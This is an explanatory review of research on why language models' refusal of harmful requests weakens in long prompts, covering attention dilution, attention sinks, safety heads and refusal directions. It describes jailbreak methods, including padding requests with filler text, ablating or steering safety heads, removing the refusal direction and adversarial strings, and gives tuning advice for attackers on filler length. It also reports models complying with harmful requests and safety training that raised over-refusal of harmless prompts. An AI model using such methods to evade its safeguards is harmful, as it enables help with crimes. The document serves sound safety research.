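# Attention Dilution and Distraction as Causes of Weakened Harm Recognition in Long Contexts

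## How a model reads a prompt and decides to refuse

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as one for help with a cybercrime. A model that usually refuses such a request on its own may answer it when it sits in a long document of harmless text. Attention dilution is a proposed explanation for this. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, measured the difference on 80 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 23.7% of them without extra text and to 58.8% with it.

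Models often still handle harmful requests safely in long contexts. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models given an explicitly stated harmful request handled it safely in 100% of cases with no surrounding text, 96% at a context length of 16,000 tokens, and 95% at 64,000. The cases where refusal fails still require an explanation of what the extra text does inside the model.

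### From tokens to a decision

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its activation. The activations then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, made up of units called neurons, processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the existing activation. Only attention moves information between tokens, so a neuron at the end of the prompt cannot respond to a dangerous word near the beginning unless attention has carried information about that word forward.

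The attention step consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. In each head, every token $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$ and every token $j$ a key vector $k_j$, both of length $d$. Their match gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{t \le i} e^{s_{it}}}$$

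The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention, between 0 and 1, that goes to token $j$. In each head, a token's weights sum to 1 and cover only that token and the ones before it. The head's output at token $i$ is the average of a third set of vectors, the values $v_j$, weighted by $a_{ij}$.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens: an opening marker, the word "bomb" and a closing marker. In one head, the closing marker's attention scores for them are 1, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Two thirds of what this head passes to the closing marker therefore comes from "bomb". Because the weights always sum to 1, adding a fourth token would reduce the weights of the other three.

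The closing marker in the example is the decision token, the last token of the input, from which the model produces its first output token. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) uses the term for guard models, separate models that label prompts or responses safe or unsafe and produce their verdict from the same position. For a refusal to begin, information about the harmful span (the tokens that state the harmful request) has to reach the decision token. A head in an early layer can copy some of this information from the harmful word to a token in between, and a later head can copy it from there to the decision token. The attention weight that the decision token gives directly to the harmful span therefore reflects only part of the information that reaches it.

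### Where refusal sits in the network

Most work on the internals of refusal starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They ran 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one to get a candidate vector $r$. The refusal direction is the candidate that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

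They then tested it in two ways. To remove it, they replaced every activation $x$, in every layer and at every token, by

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The quantity $\hat r \cdot x$ is the refusal component, a measure of how far an activation points along the refusal direction. Without it the models largely stopped refusing. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, the share of harmful answers from Qwen 7B rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama-2 7B went from 0% to 22.6% with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation; without that prompt the altered model reached 79.9%. Scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic barely moved, which makes it unlikely that the edit had simply broken the models. The opposite test was to add $r$ to the activations on harmless instructions, and the models began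 to refuse those. Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

Describing refusal as a single direction now looks like a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them distinct, though the directions for safety and content-policy refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing ability or unclear instructions. Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that whole cones of directions can mediate refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026). The size of the refusal component at the decision token is still a useful rough measure of how strong the refusal signal is for a given prompt.

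Several teams have looked for the attention heads that help write that component into the decision token. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled the heads of Llama-2-7b-chat one at a time and found that most of the 1,024 made no difference to refusal, but a few mattered a great deal. Disabling the single most important head for each request, about 0.006% of the model's parameters, raised the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a response judged to fulfil them) from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7b, a related model, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55. Heads whose removal markedly weakens refusal are called safety heads.

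How one disables a head turns out to matter. Zhou and colleagues had two methods. One flattened the head's attention, so that a token at position $i$ gave the same weight, $1/i$, to every token up to and including itself. The other left attention alone and shrank the head's output to almost nothing. With heads ranked by their effect over a whole dataset, flattening one head added 0.63 and 0.58 to the attack success rate on two sets of requests, while shrinking one changed it by 0.01 at most. A head that reads from everywhere equally does more damage than one that contributes nothing, perhaps because the rest of the network can make up for a missing output more easily than for a misleading one. (Output does count when enough of it goes: shrinking five heads picked separately for each request added 0.28 and 0.44.)

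Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found a similar asymmetry. Zeroing up to 20 heads flipped at most one refusal in each of three models, but inputs that drew attention elsewhere in the same layers made two of the models comply with about a third of harmful requests. These heads attend to the system prompt rather than the request, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether a model detects harm in what the user wrote.

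Silencing attention heads can be enough to stop a model from refusing if the heads are chosen by how much they contribute to the refusal signal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction at the last token. In its worked example, Llama-3 refused a request, then answered it in detail once the top 50 heads were silenced. Qwen, however, increasingly replied that it did not understand the question, in 4% of cases with 100 heads silenced and 46% with 200. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) reports that pushing the outputs of only eight heads against the refusal direction raised attack success from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3-8B and 81.6% in Llama-2-7B. The same push on about 20 random heads produced success rates of 4.0% and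 10.2%. Because the push subtracts refusal signal by design, the experiment shows that a few heads can change the decision, but not whether a long prompt ever causes them to lose that signal.

These methods locate the heads in different layers. Zhou's most important head is in an early layer, as are most of Yin's, while Huang's are concentrated in the middle and upper layers. Some of this difference may arise because heads in different layers do different jobs. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, compared prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", and searched for heads in which the last input token attends more to that word when it is harmful. They found these detection heads mainly in early and middle layers. Removing them weakened the later heads that write refusal into the response, and removing the neurons in between weakened those later heads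 even more. Amplifying both sets of heads and the neurons between them raised the average share of safe responses across six models from 43.2% to 69.7% under one attack.

Dilution would have to act on Chu's circuit, since the circuit's first stage is by definition attention from the decision token to a harmful word. But these teams ran their ablations on short requests, in models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. They did not test whether a long prompt affects the heads in the same way as ablation.

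### The dilution hypothesis and its rivals

The dilution hypothesis holds that it does, through three links:

1. Added text lowers the attention weight that safety heads give to the harmful span.
2. With less weight on the harmful span, these heads pass on a weaker harm signal, and the refusal component at the decision token shrinks.
3. When the signal is weak enough, the model starts an answer instead of a refusal.

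*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) describes the process in nearly these terms for models that reason at length before answering, and Chen and colleagues do the same for guard models, which give an "unsafe" verdict instead of a refusal. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) applies the idea, under the name "context dilution", to models that handle images and call tools, where tool outputs pile up between the request and the final answer. Repeating the original request in the context reduced how often those models failed to refuse. That fits dilution, but repeating the request also makes it more recent, which may help for separate reasons.

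Adding filler (harmless text around the harmful span) doesn't necessarily prevent a refusal. An attention head might score the harmful words so far above everything else that filler hardly changes its attention weights. Later neurons might restore a weakened signal to full strength. Or a much weaker signal might still be enough for a refusal. Evidence that attention to the harmful words drops in long prompts is therefore evidence against the first possibility, but has little bearing on the other two.

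Four other accounts could explain the same failure. The closest is redirection, in which particular text draws attention away from the harmful span, regardless of the prompt's length. Arditi and colleagues observed this with one adversarial string in one model, Qwen 1.8B. The string, which was optimised to defeat refusal, drew the attention of eight important heads away from the instruction and suppressed the refusal component, while a random string of the same length left the component high. Another account is learning from examples, as in many-shot jailbreaking, where the prompt contains many example dialogues of harmful compliance and the model continues the pattern.

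A third possibility is that long prompts make models worse at everything, including refusal. If so, models should give more clumsy or irrelevant answers as well as fewer refusals. Shah and colleagues found something like this in Mistral-7B. As the harmless text grew, the model refused less and less, but its rate of harmful answers fell from 58% to 54.5%. In Llama-3.1, the rate of harmful answers more than doubled, which a general loss of ability cannot explain.

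The last rival explanation is unfamiliarity. Safety training uses mostly short inputs, and Shah and colleagues point out that refusals in the training data typically come straight after the request. A long prompt may therefore fall outside what the model learned to refuse. Unfamiliarity and dilution are hard to separate with ordinary filler, because it lengthens the prompt and shrinks the harmful share at the same time. If the added text is itself harmful, the prompt still gets longer but the harmful share does not shrink, so only unfamiliarity predicts a failure.

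### What the experiments measure

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Researchers often compute it by searching responses for stock phrases. The list in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), taken from earlier work, includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never" and "is not", so a fully harmful answer that contains "never" counts as a refusal.

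The attack success rate is stricter because it counts only responses that fulfil the request. It usually depends on another model as judge, and judges can fail to apply the stricter standard. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that its judge flagged 61% to 70% of responses to harmless prompts, and that the judge's score on harmful prompts was within 0.01 of one minus the refusal rate, so it was detecting only non-refusal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) adds that "success" may refer to single answers or to requests with at least one successful answer in several attempts. Comparisons between conditions within one study are therefore safer than comparisons of percentages across studies.

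For guard models, the measure is unsafe recall, the share of unsafe texts that the guard labels unsafe. Evaluations also need a measure for safe texts, because a guard that labels everything unsafe has perfect unsafe recall.

These measures do not show whether a model recognized a request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two positions. Harmful requests that the model accepted grouped with other harmful requests at the last token of the instruction, but with accepted harmless requests at the last token of the whole input. When the team asked the model whether a harmless prompt could cause harm, shifting its activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, but shifting them along the refusal direction generally did not. Yin and colleagues likewise found heads in the middle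 layers that stayed active when attacks succeeded. A detector that used such internal signals in Gemma-2B scored 0.976 out of 1 on one attack benchmark, compared with 0.270 for the model's own refusals. However, in *HARC* (2026), one attack suppressed refusal and left the harmfulness signal in the prompt intact, while another suppressed both.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so no amount of filler after a harmful span can change the activations at the span's own tokens. If the model registers harm at those tokens, later filler can't affect that, but it can weaken the transfer of that information to the decision token. Filler before the span can interfere with both the recognition of harm at the span's tokens and the transfer.

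## What the arithmetic of attention predicts when text is added

The softmax formula shows how much attention a harmful request loses in a longer prompt, provided the attention scores are known. Consider one head, reading from the decision token, in a prompt with $m$ harmful tokens and $n$ filler tokens. Suppose every filler token has a score of 0 and every harmful token a score of $d$. (Setting the filler to 0 loses nothing, because a softmax depends only on differences between scores.) A filler token then adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator and a harmful token adds $e^d$, so the harmful span as a whole receives the share

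$$A = \frac{m e^d}{m e^d + n}$$

If a harmful request is 40 tokens long, a sentence or two, and $d = 3$, each of its tokens weighs as much as about 20 filler tokens, and the whole request weighs as much as 803. Among 1,000 filler tokens, the request gets 803/1,803 of the attention, or 44.5%. Among 32,000, it gets 2.4%, although the request and its scores are the same.

The span keeps half of the attention when $m e^d = n$, or $d = \ln(n/m)$. The required difference is 3.2 with 1,000 filler tokens and 6.7 with 32,000. Multiplying the filler by 32 therefore raises it by only 3.5. A head that scored harmful words 10 above filler would still give them 96% of its attention with 32,000 filler tokens. Whether dilution matters for refusal depends on how large these differences are in real heads.

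In pure dilution, extra tokens enlarge the denominator but leave the existing scores unchanged, so all the existing weights shrink by the same factor. The ratio between the span's weight and that of any other token in the original prompt therefore stays the same. If that ratio drops, scores have changed too, and the number of tokens cannot fully explain the weaker attention to the span.

### Limits on how far scores can differ

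Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution eventually overtakes every ordinary softmax head. If the scores always lie within a distance $\delta$ of one another, the weight $a$ of any single token among $n$ satisfies

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le a \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Both bounds go to zero as $n$ grows, an effect known as dispersion. The proof then shows that a transformer's scores are bounded, because its vocabulary is finite and each layer turns a bounded set of activations into another bounded set. Training therefore cannot produce a head that stays sharp at every length.

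The theorem doesn't specify when a given head fails, because that depends on $\delta$, the spread of its scores. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in two of Google's open Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, and found averages of 5.7 and 5.8. With a spread of 5.7, a head can give a harmful 40-token span at most 75% of its attention in a prompt of 4,000 tokens and 27% in one of 32,000. These limits assume that every harmful token has the highest score and every other token the lowest, so an average head is clearly exposed to dilution. But the widest spreads were 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger, and at 14.8 the limit for 32,000 tokens is above 99.9%. Safety heads are few, and they could be among the heads with the widest spreads.

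In a small experiment, dispersion made a one-head network less accurate as the number of items grew. The network was trained to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report which of ten classes it belonged to. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 70.1% with 512 and 12.4% with 16,384, which is not far above guessing.

When a head's attention is fully dispersed over $n$ tokens, every token gets a weight of $1/n$. Zhou and colleagues came close to this state by flattening the attention of single heads, which sharply raised attack success on short requests. This is good reason to think that fully dispersing a safety head's attention would weaken refusal, but it is uncertain whether filler ever disperses it that far.

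### Attention sinks

The simple formula leaves out the first token, which gets most of the attention in many heads. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that beyond its bottom two layers, Llama-2-7B attends heavily to the first token, whatever it is. They named such tokens attention sinks. Their explanation is that the weights must sum to 1, so attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is visible to all the others.

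"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested whether the meaning of the first few tokens, which act as the sink, matters. Llama-2-13B was run on a book with only the latest 1,024 tokens kept in memory, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

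*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that in Llama-3-8B the first token, which acts as an attention sink, has a much smaller value vector than other tokens, so attending to it adds little to a head's output. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is useful because it limits how much attention mixes information between tokens. In a deep model with a long input, too much mixing makes all the activations alike. When "greatest" was changed to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens if the start-of-text token had been removed. Sinks are also stronger in larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 78% in the 405B version.

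Barbero and colleagues also describe a Gemma head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. A head that detects harm might work similarly, attending to the first token as an attention sink until a dangerous word appears. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models need sinks for certain tasks that require them to respond only to a trigger.

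If the example also includes a sink that weighs as much as 10,000 filler tokens, which corresponds to a score of 9.2, the span's share is 803/11,803, or 6.8%, with 1,000 filler tokens and 1.9% with 32,000. The share falls by a factor of 3.6, compared with 18 without the sink. The added filler takes attention mostly from the sink, whose share drops from 85% to 23%. This agrees with what Gu and colleagues found, that sinks weaken as inputs get longer.

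Filler can also disturb attention sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports additional sinks in tests of 11 model families. These form in the middle layers, where the main sink weakens. If added text supplies a new sink, the effect is closer to redirecting attention than to diluting it. When Gu and colleagues gave Mistral and Llama models a single repeated token, the usual sink disappeared, so padding a prompt with one repeated symbol may remove the sink as well as add length.

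### Encoding and readout

Added text can interfere with encoding, in which the model builds up the activations at the request's own tokens, and with readout, in which later tokens collect information from them. Filler affects encoding only if it comes before the request, where it competes with the request's earlier words for the attention of its later tokens. Suppose one dangerous word in a 40-token request has an attention score 3 higher than every other token's. The last request token gives that word 34% of its attention when the request stands alone, and 0.06% when 32,000 filler tokens precede it. Distant filler has little effect on heads that attend mostly to recent tokens, a pattern Xiao and colleagues found in the bottom two layers of Llama-2-7B.

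For readout, the formula has no term for position, so 32,000 tokens of filler dilute the span equally whether they come before or after it. If the two placements affect refusal differently, the cause must be encoding, copies of the request's content in neighbouring tokens, or the model's preference for certain positions.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, isolated readout in a task unrelated to harm. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document that answers a question. Each document's tokens could attend only to that document, while the question could attend to all of them, so adding documents left the encoding of the right one essentially unchanged. The model's accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000, or about a million tokens. In layer 19, where the model settles on its answer,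 the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only 36%, because material from the wrong documents had replaced the right document's contribution.

The loss was far larger than the simple formula predicts. In the six heads of layer 19 that do the retrieving, the right document's attention weight fell from 0.82 to 0.002, so its odds fell by a factor of about 2,800. The collection had grown by a factor of 20, and with constant scores the odds would have fallen by the same factor. The rest of the drop came from lower scores, as the right document's highest score fell from 25.3 to 13.9. Its keys had barely changed, so the cause must be the query. A plausible reason is that the question's tokens had already absorbed text from wrong documents in earlier layers. If so, dilution compounds, because attention lost in one layer lowers the scores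 in the next.

This is an extreme case. The model had trained on collections of 256 documents, and the wrong documents included many near misses. But Google's Gemini-3-flash, which had no special training for the task, also declined over the same range, from 95.0% to 16.2%.

### Changing the softmax

If dilution comes from the softmax, changing the softmax should reduce it. The simplest change is to the temperature, which divides all scores before the model takes exponentials. Halving it doubles every score. In the example, each harmful token then weighs as much as 403 filler tokens instead of 20. But the sink's score also doubles, from 9.2 to 18.4, so the sink weighs about as much as 100 million filler tokens.

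| Head | Span's share with 1,000 filler tokens | Span's share with 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No sink | 44.5% | 2.4% |
| With sink | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| No sink, half the temperature | 94.2% | 33.5% |
| With sink, half the temperature | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Sharpening shifts attention toward whichever token already has the highest score. This brings attention back to the harmful span in a head without a sink, but removes the little attention the span had in a head that attends mostly to its sink. Veličković and colleagues point out that in large inputs the wrong item may have the highest score, in which case a temperature of zero would give it all the attention. Their gentler method, which lowers the temperature when attention is spread out, raised accuracy with 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%.

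Other methods sharpen attention more as the context gets longer. Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025, multiplies the scores by $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a learned constant. A harmful token then weighs as much as $n^{sd}$ filler tokens, which grows at least as fast as $n$ if $sd$ is at least 1. In the model of Gollapudi and colleagues, this raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Passing only the 256 best-scoring documents to the later layers raised it to 18.8%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model. These improvements are good evidence that competition for attention was causing the failure.

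Hayase and Karakida (2026) proved in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the sharpening needed at a given length depends on how many tokens score close to the top. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens whose score is within $t$ of the highest. The critical multiplier for the scores is the largest value of $\ln N(t)/t$. As the multiplier rises from well below this value to well above it, attention shifts from being spread among the leading tokens to falling almost entirely on one. For a single harmful token that scores 3 above all the filler in a context of $n$ tokens, the critical value is about $\ln(n)/3$, or 2.3 at 1,000 tokens and 3.5 at 32,000. If much of the filler scores only slightly lower than the harmful token, the head needs far more sharpening. No single rule for scaling the multiplier with length suits every model. Qwen-7B-Chat,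 on texts beyond its training length, predicted best when the multiplier grew roughly as $(\ln n)^2$ or a little faster, while a small GPT model trained from scratch learned a multiplier that grew more slowly than $\ln n$.

Removing attention sinks does not by itself remove dilution. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant to the softmax denominator, so that a head can attend to nothing and needs no sink. The filler still competes with the span for attention, however, and when Gollapudi and colleagues trained with a learned version of such a constant, accuracy with 10,000 documents reached only 2.5%. Removing a sink also does not necessarily increase attention to the relevant tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that when a sink among the image tokens of vision-language models was removed,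 its attention went to the sink in the text instead of to the object in question, and the answers hardly changed.

More radical designs remove the fixed total or let some weights be exactly zero. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each token's weight independently of the others. In a model with a billion parameters, this reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to about 2% but made predictions slightly worse. Extra tokens cannot reduce a harmful word's weight in such a model, but they still add to the head's output. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies α-entmax, a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of zero, so adding more of them need not change anything.

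### Distraction in ordinary question answering

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, tested whether lost attention causes wrong answers. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and measured each head's attention to that document while the model wrote its response. Only 37 of the 672 heads gave it an average weight above 0.1. Zhu and colleagues call the heads with the highest averages contextual heads.

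The study then looked at questions that the model could answer from the right document alone. The top contextual head gave the right document a weight of 0.290 when the model also answered correctly with all 20 documents, and 0.106 when it did not. When the model failed, the most distracting wrong document received 0.202. Both cases had 20 documents, so something other than length separated success from failure.

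The ratio test for pure dilution supports the same conclusion. When the right document stood alone, this head gave it 3.0 times as much attention as it gave the sink. With 20 documents, the ratio was 2.5 when the model answered correctly, which is close to what dilution alone would produce, but 1.1 when it answered wrongly. These are ratios of averages, so they are only rough, but they suggest that the extra documents diluted attention in every case and that the model tended to fail when the right document's scores had also dropped.

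To test causation, Zhu and colleagues changed the total weight $\pi$ that a head gave the right document to $\pi^\tau$ and rescaled the other weights so that the sum stayed at 1. An exponent below 1 increases attention to the document, and one above 1 decreases it. Increasing attention in the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 0.59 to 0.916, higher than the 0.847 the model reached when given only the right document. Decreasing attention in the same heads lowered accuracy to 0.320, close to the 0.276 the model scored without the right document. Reweighting up to 20 random heads made almost no difference.

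So a few heads can determine whether a model uses a passage in a cluttered prompt, and restoring their attention to the passage can correct a failure to use it. The dilution hypothesis requires safety heads to behave the same way. But the analogy is imperfect, because answering a question requires specific content from the right document, whereas refusing requires only a sign that something in the prompt is harmful, and a faint sign might be enough.

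### Attention weight is not influence

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and its value vector. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.05 on one of length 5. The attention weight alone therefore doesn't show whether a token affects the output.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in image models that look identical in a map of attention weights. One has a tiny value vector, and attending to it does nothing. The other has a value vector of normal size, which the head uses to broadcast the same information to many tokens. Setting the sink's value to zero left later activations nearly the same for the first kind but changed them for the second.

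The same problem makes it unclear which number matters for recognizing harmful requests. In the example with a sink, the span's attention weight falls from 6.8% to 1.9%, so the harm signal would shrink by a factor of 3.6 for a later neuron that responds to its absolute size. But if the sink's value vector is close to zero, nearly all of the head's output comes from the span and the filler, and the span's share of that mixture falls from 44.5% to 2.4%, the same as without a sink. For a neuron that responds to this share, the signal would shrink by a factor of 18. This second figure overstates the loss if the filler's value vectors point in many directions and cancel out.

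The decision token's attention weights also don't measure the information that reaches it indirectly, through copies in other tokens. Attention measurements therefore need support from interventions like Zhu's or from direct measurements of the refusal component.

### Predictions for harmful requests

With the scores held constant, dilution makes these predictions about attention to a harmful span:

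- Doubling the filler halves the odds $A/(1-A)$ in a head without a sink. The early filler does the most damage: the first 1,000 tokens take the span's share from 100% to 44.5%, and the next 1,000 take it to 28.7%. In a head with the sink from the example, short filler has little effect. The share is 7.4% with no filler, 6.8% with 1,000 tokens and 3.9% with 10,000.
- Irrelevant filler should work, and its meaning should matter only through its scores. Filler that scores 2 instead of 0 counts for 7.4 times as many tokens, so 1,000 tokens of it would cut the span's share to 9.8%. In a head that looks for harm, such filler might be a crime report or a chemistry text. But these could carry some harm signal of their own, in which case attention to the request would fall without making a refusal less likely.
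- Repeating the harmful span should undo the loss. Without a sink, the share depends only on the ratio of $n$ to $m$, so among 32,000 filler tokens five copies of the request would get 11.2% and 32 copies would get back to 44.5%. With the sink, 32 copies would receive 38%, far more than the 6.8% that one copy receives among 1,000 tokens. A long prompt with a constant proportion of harmful text should therefore be at least as easy to recognise as a short one.

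## Experiments that add harmless text around a harmful request

If dilution weakens refusal, adding harmless text to a harmful request should make a model comply more often. Shah and colleagues tested this on four models, using 80 HarmBench requests on topics such as cybercrime, misinformation and copyright violation. A language model wrote harmless passages about the subject of each request without giving the answer, and the team combined each request with increasing amounts of this text. A classifier judged whether the responses fulfilled the requests. The table gives the attack success rates.

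| Model | No added text | Long harmless text | Approximate change, in requests out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.7% | 58.8% | +28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 42.5% | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | +5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 58% | 54.5% | −3 |

The effect is large in Llama and Qwen. The changes in Gemini and Mistral amount to only a few requests, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

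Even short filler had an effect. The team ran each request 100 times and calculated whether an attacker with a fixed number of tokens would do better with many short attempts or fewer long ones. With 10,000 tokens, the best choice was to add about 1,000 tokens of harmless text to each attempt. This allowed only nine attempts, compared with 100 without added text, but the nine succeeded on more requests. A request that gets a harmful answer only 5% of the time still has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts. The harmless text must therefore have worked on some requests that the model refuses almost every time when they stand alone. An effect this large from 1,000 tokens matches what dilution predicts for a head without a sink, whose attention to the request falls by more than half at that length.

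### Larger models in unrelated text

Added text hardly affects other models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested 15 of them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 requests from AdvBench, another standard collection. Each request appeared word for word at a random place in text from unrelated books, and the prompt ended with a neutral question about the inserted material. With 64,000 tokens of book text, the average safety score was only about 5 percentage points lower than with none. More than half of that loss came from one model, Gemini-3-flash, whose score dropped to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000. Nine of the 15 models scored at least 98% at the longest length.

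The result doesn't depend much on the choice of requests. Three of the models also ran on all 520 AdvBench requests and averaged 97.4% at 64,000 tokens. On 100 HarmBench requests, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b went from 98% with no book text to 92% at 64,000 tokens, and its open model GPT-oss-120b went from 97% to 91%.

These scores suggest a limit to the damage dilution can do in such models. In the example head without a sink, a 40-token request keeps 4.8% of the attention among 16,000 filler tokens and 1.2% among 64,000. If the safety heads of the nine best models worked like that, only about 1% of their attention would have stayed on the request, yet at most two answers in 100 changed. Either their safety heads score harmful words much further above filler than the example head does, or the models can still refuse when very little attention remains on the request.

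Several differences between the two studies could explain why one found a large effect and the other a small one. They differ in whether the added text was related to the request, and in whether the request came first or at a random place. The models also differ in their safety training, which probably matters a lot. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, scored only 72% on requests stated word for word, while two versions of it with extra safety training scored 100%. (The extra training also raised the share of harmless prompts that the model refused on a separate test, from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.) Harmless text had the worst effect on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which already gave harmful answers to almost a quarter of the requests with no added text.

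The safety score is also lenient. A judge model rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, which meant the response completely fulfilled the request, counted as unsafe. A response counted as safe if it contained prohibited content but did not directly fulfil the request, or if the model did not detect the request among the book text.

A control with harmless requests suggests how often a model overlooks the request. GPT-oss-20b handled 95% of these correctly with no book text, 90% at 16,000 tokens and 75% at 64,000. Its safety score for harmful requests at 64,000 tokens was 99%, but it may have overlooked as many as a quarter of them. Safe responses to overlooked requests are not evidence that the model can recognize harm in a long context.

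### Fewer refusals without more harmful answers

Shah and colleagues also recorded how often the models did not refuse. This non-refusal rate was consistently higher than the attack success rate, because some responses neither refused the request nor fulfilled it. For Mistral, the gap widened as the text grew.

This gap matters for dilution because a model must attend to a request to answer it as well as to refuse it. If added text reduced attention to the request equally in every head, the model would refuse less, but it would also understand the request less well and give worse answers. For attack success to rise, as it did in Llama and Qwen, the added text must weaken the model's ability to refuse before it weakens its understanding of the request.

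This could happen in at least two ways. Safety heads might score the words of a request less sharply than the heads that process instructions, so dilution would affect them earlier. The difference might also come from timing. A refusal usually has to begin within the first few words of the response, whereas a model that has started to answer attends to the request again with every token it writes, which gives it many chances to pick up what it missed. Attack success rates alone are not enough to test either explanation.

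Understanding sometimes fails too in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm. This benchmark tests agents on harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, using simulated tools. They chose the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions and a hint about the first tool to use, so that failures would reflect the padding and not the task's difficulty. They also ran harmless tasks of the same kind. In the main experiment, they placed random tokens after the task as padding.

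Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, refused about 80% of the harmful tasks without padding and far fewer with it. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the refusal rate at 200,000 tokens is about 10% in the abstract but half its original level in the results section. Fewer refusals did not make the model more dangerous, because its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks fell steeply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. By 200,000 tokens it completed no harmless tasks, although xAI gives its context window as 2 million tokens. A model in that state can neither refuse a task nor perform it, so a general loss of ability explains the result at least as well as dilution does.

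DeepSeek-V3.1 came closer to the pattern in Llama and Qwen. As padding increased to 50,000 tokens, its refusal rate fell and its score on harmful tasks rose. Its score on harmless tasks dropped by only 10 percentage points over the whole range, so it could still do the work. But the effect was small, and it reversed near the model's maximum input length, where refusals jumped.

Hadeliya and colleagues also separated immediate refusals from those that came after the agent had used a tool. Late refusals were a small share of the total, but that share grew with the length of the padding, especially in Grok 4 Fast. Padding may weaken the harm signal from the task description, so that the agent recognizes the harm only when its own actions add new evidence at the end of the prompt. However, some tasks begin with a step that is harmless by itself, such as a web search, and an agent might reasonably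 object only when it has to post the result.

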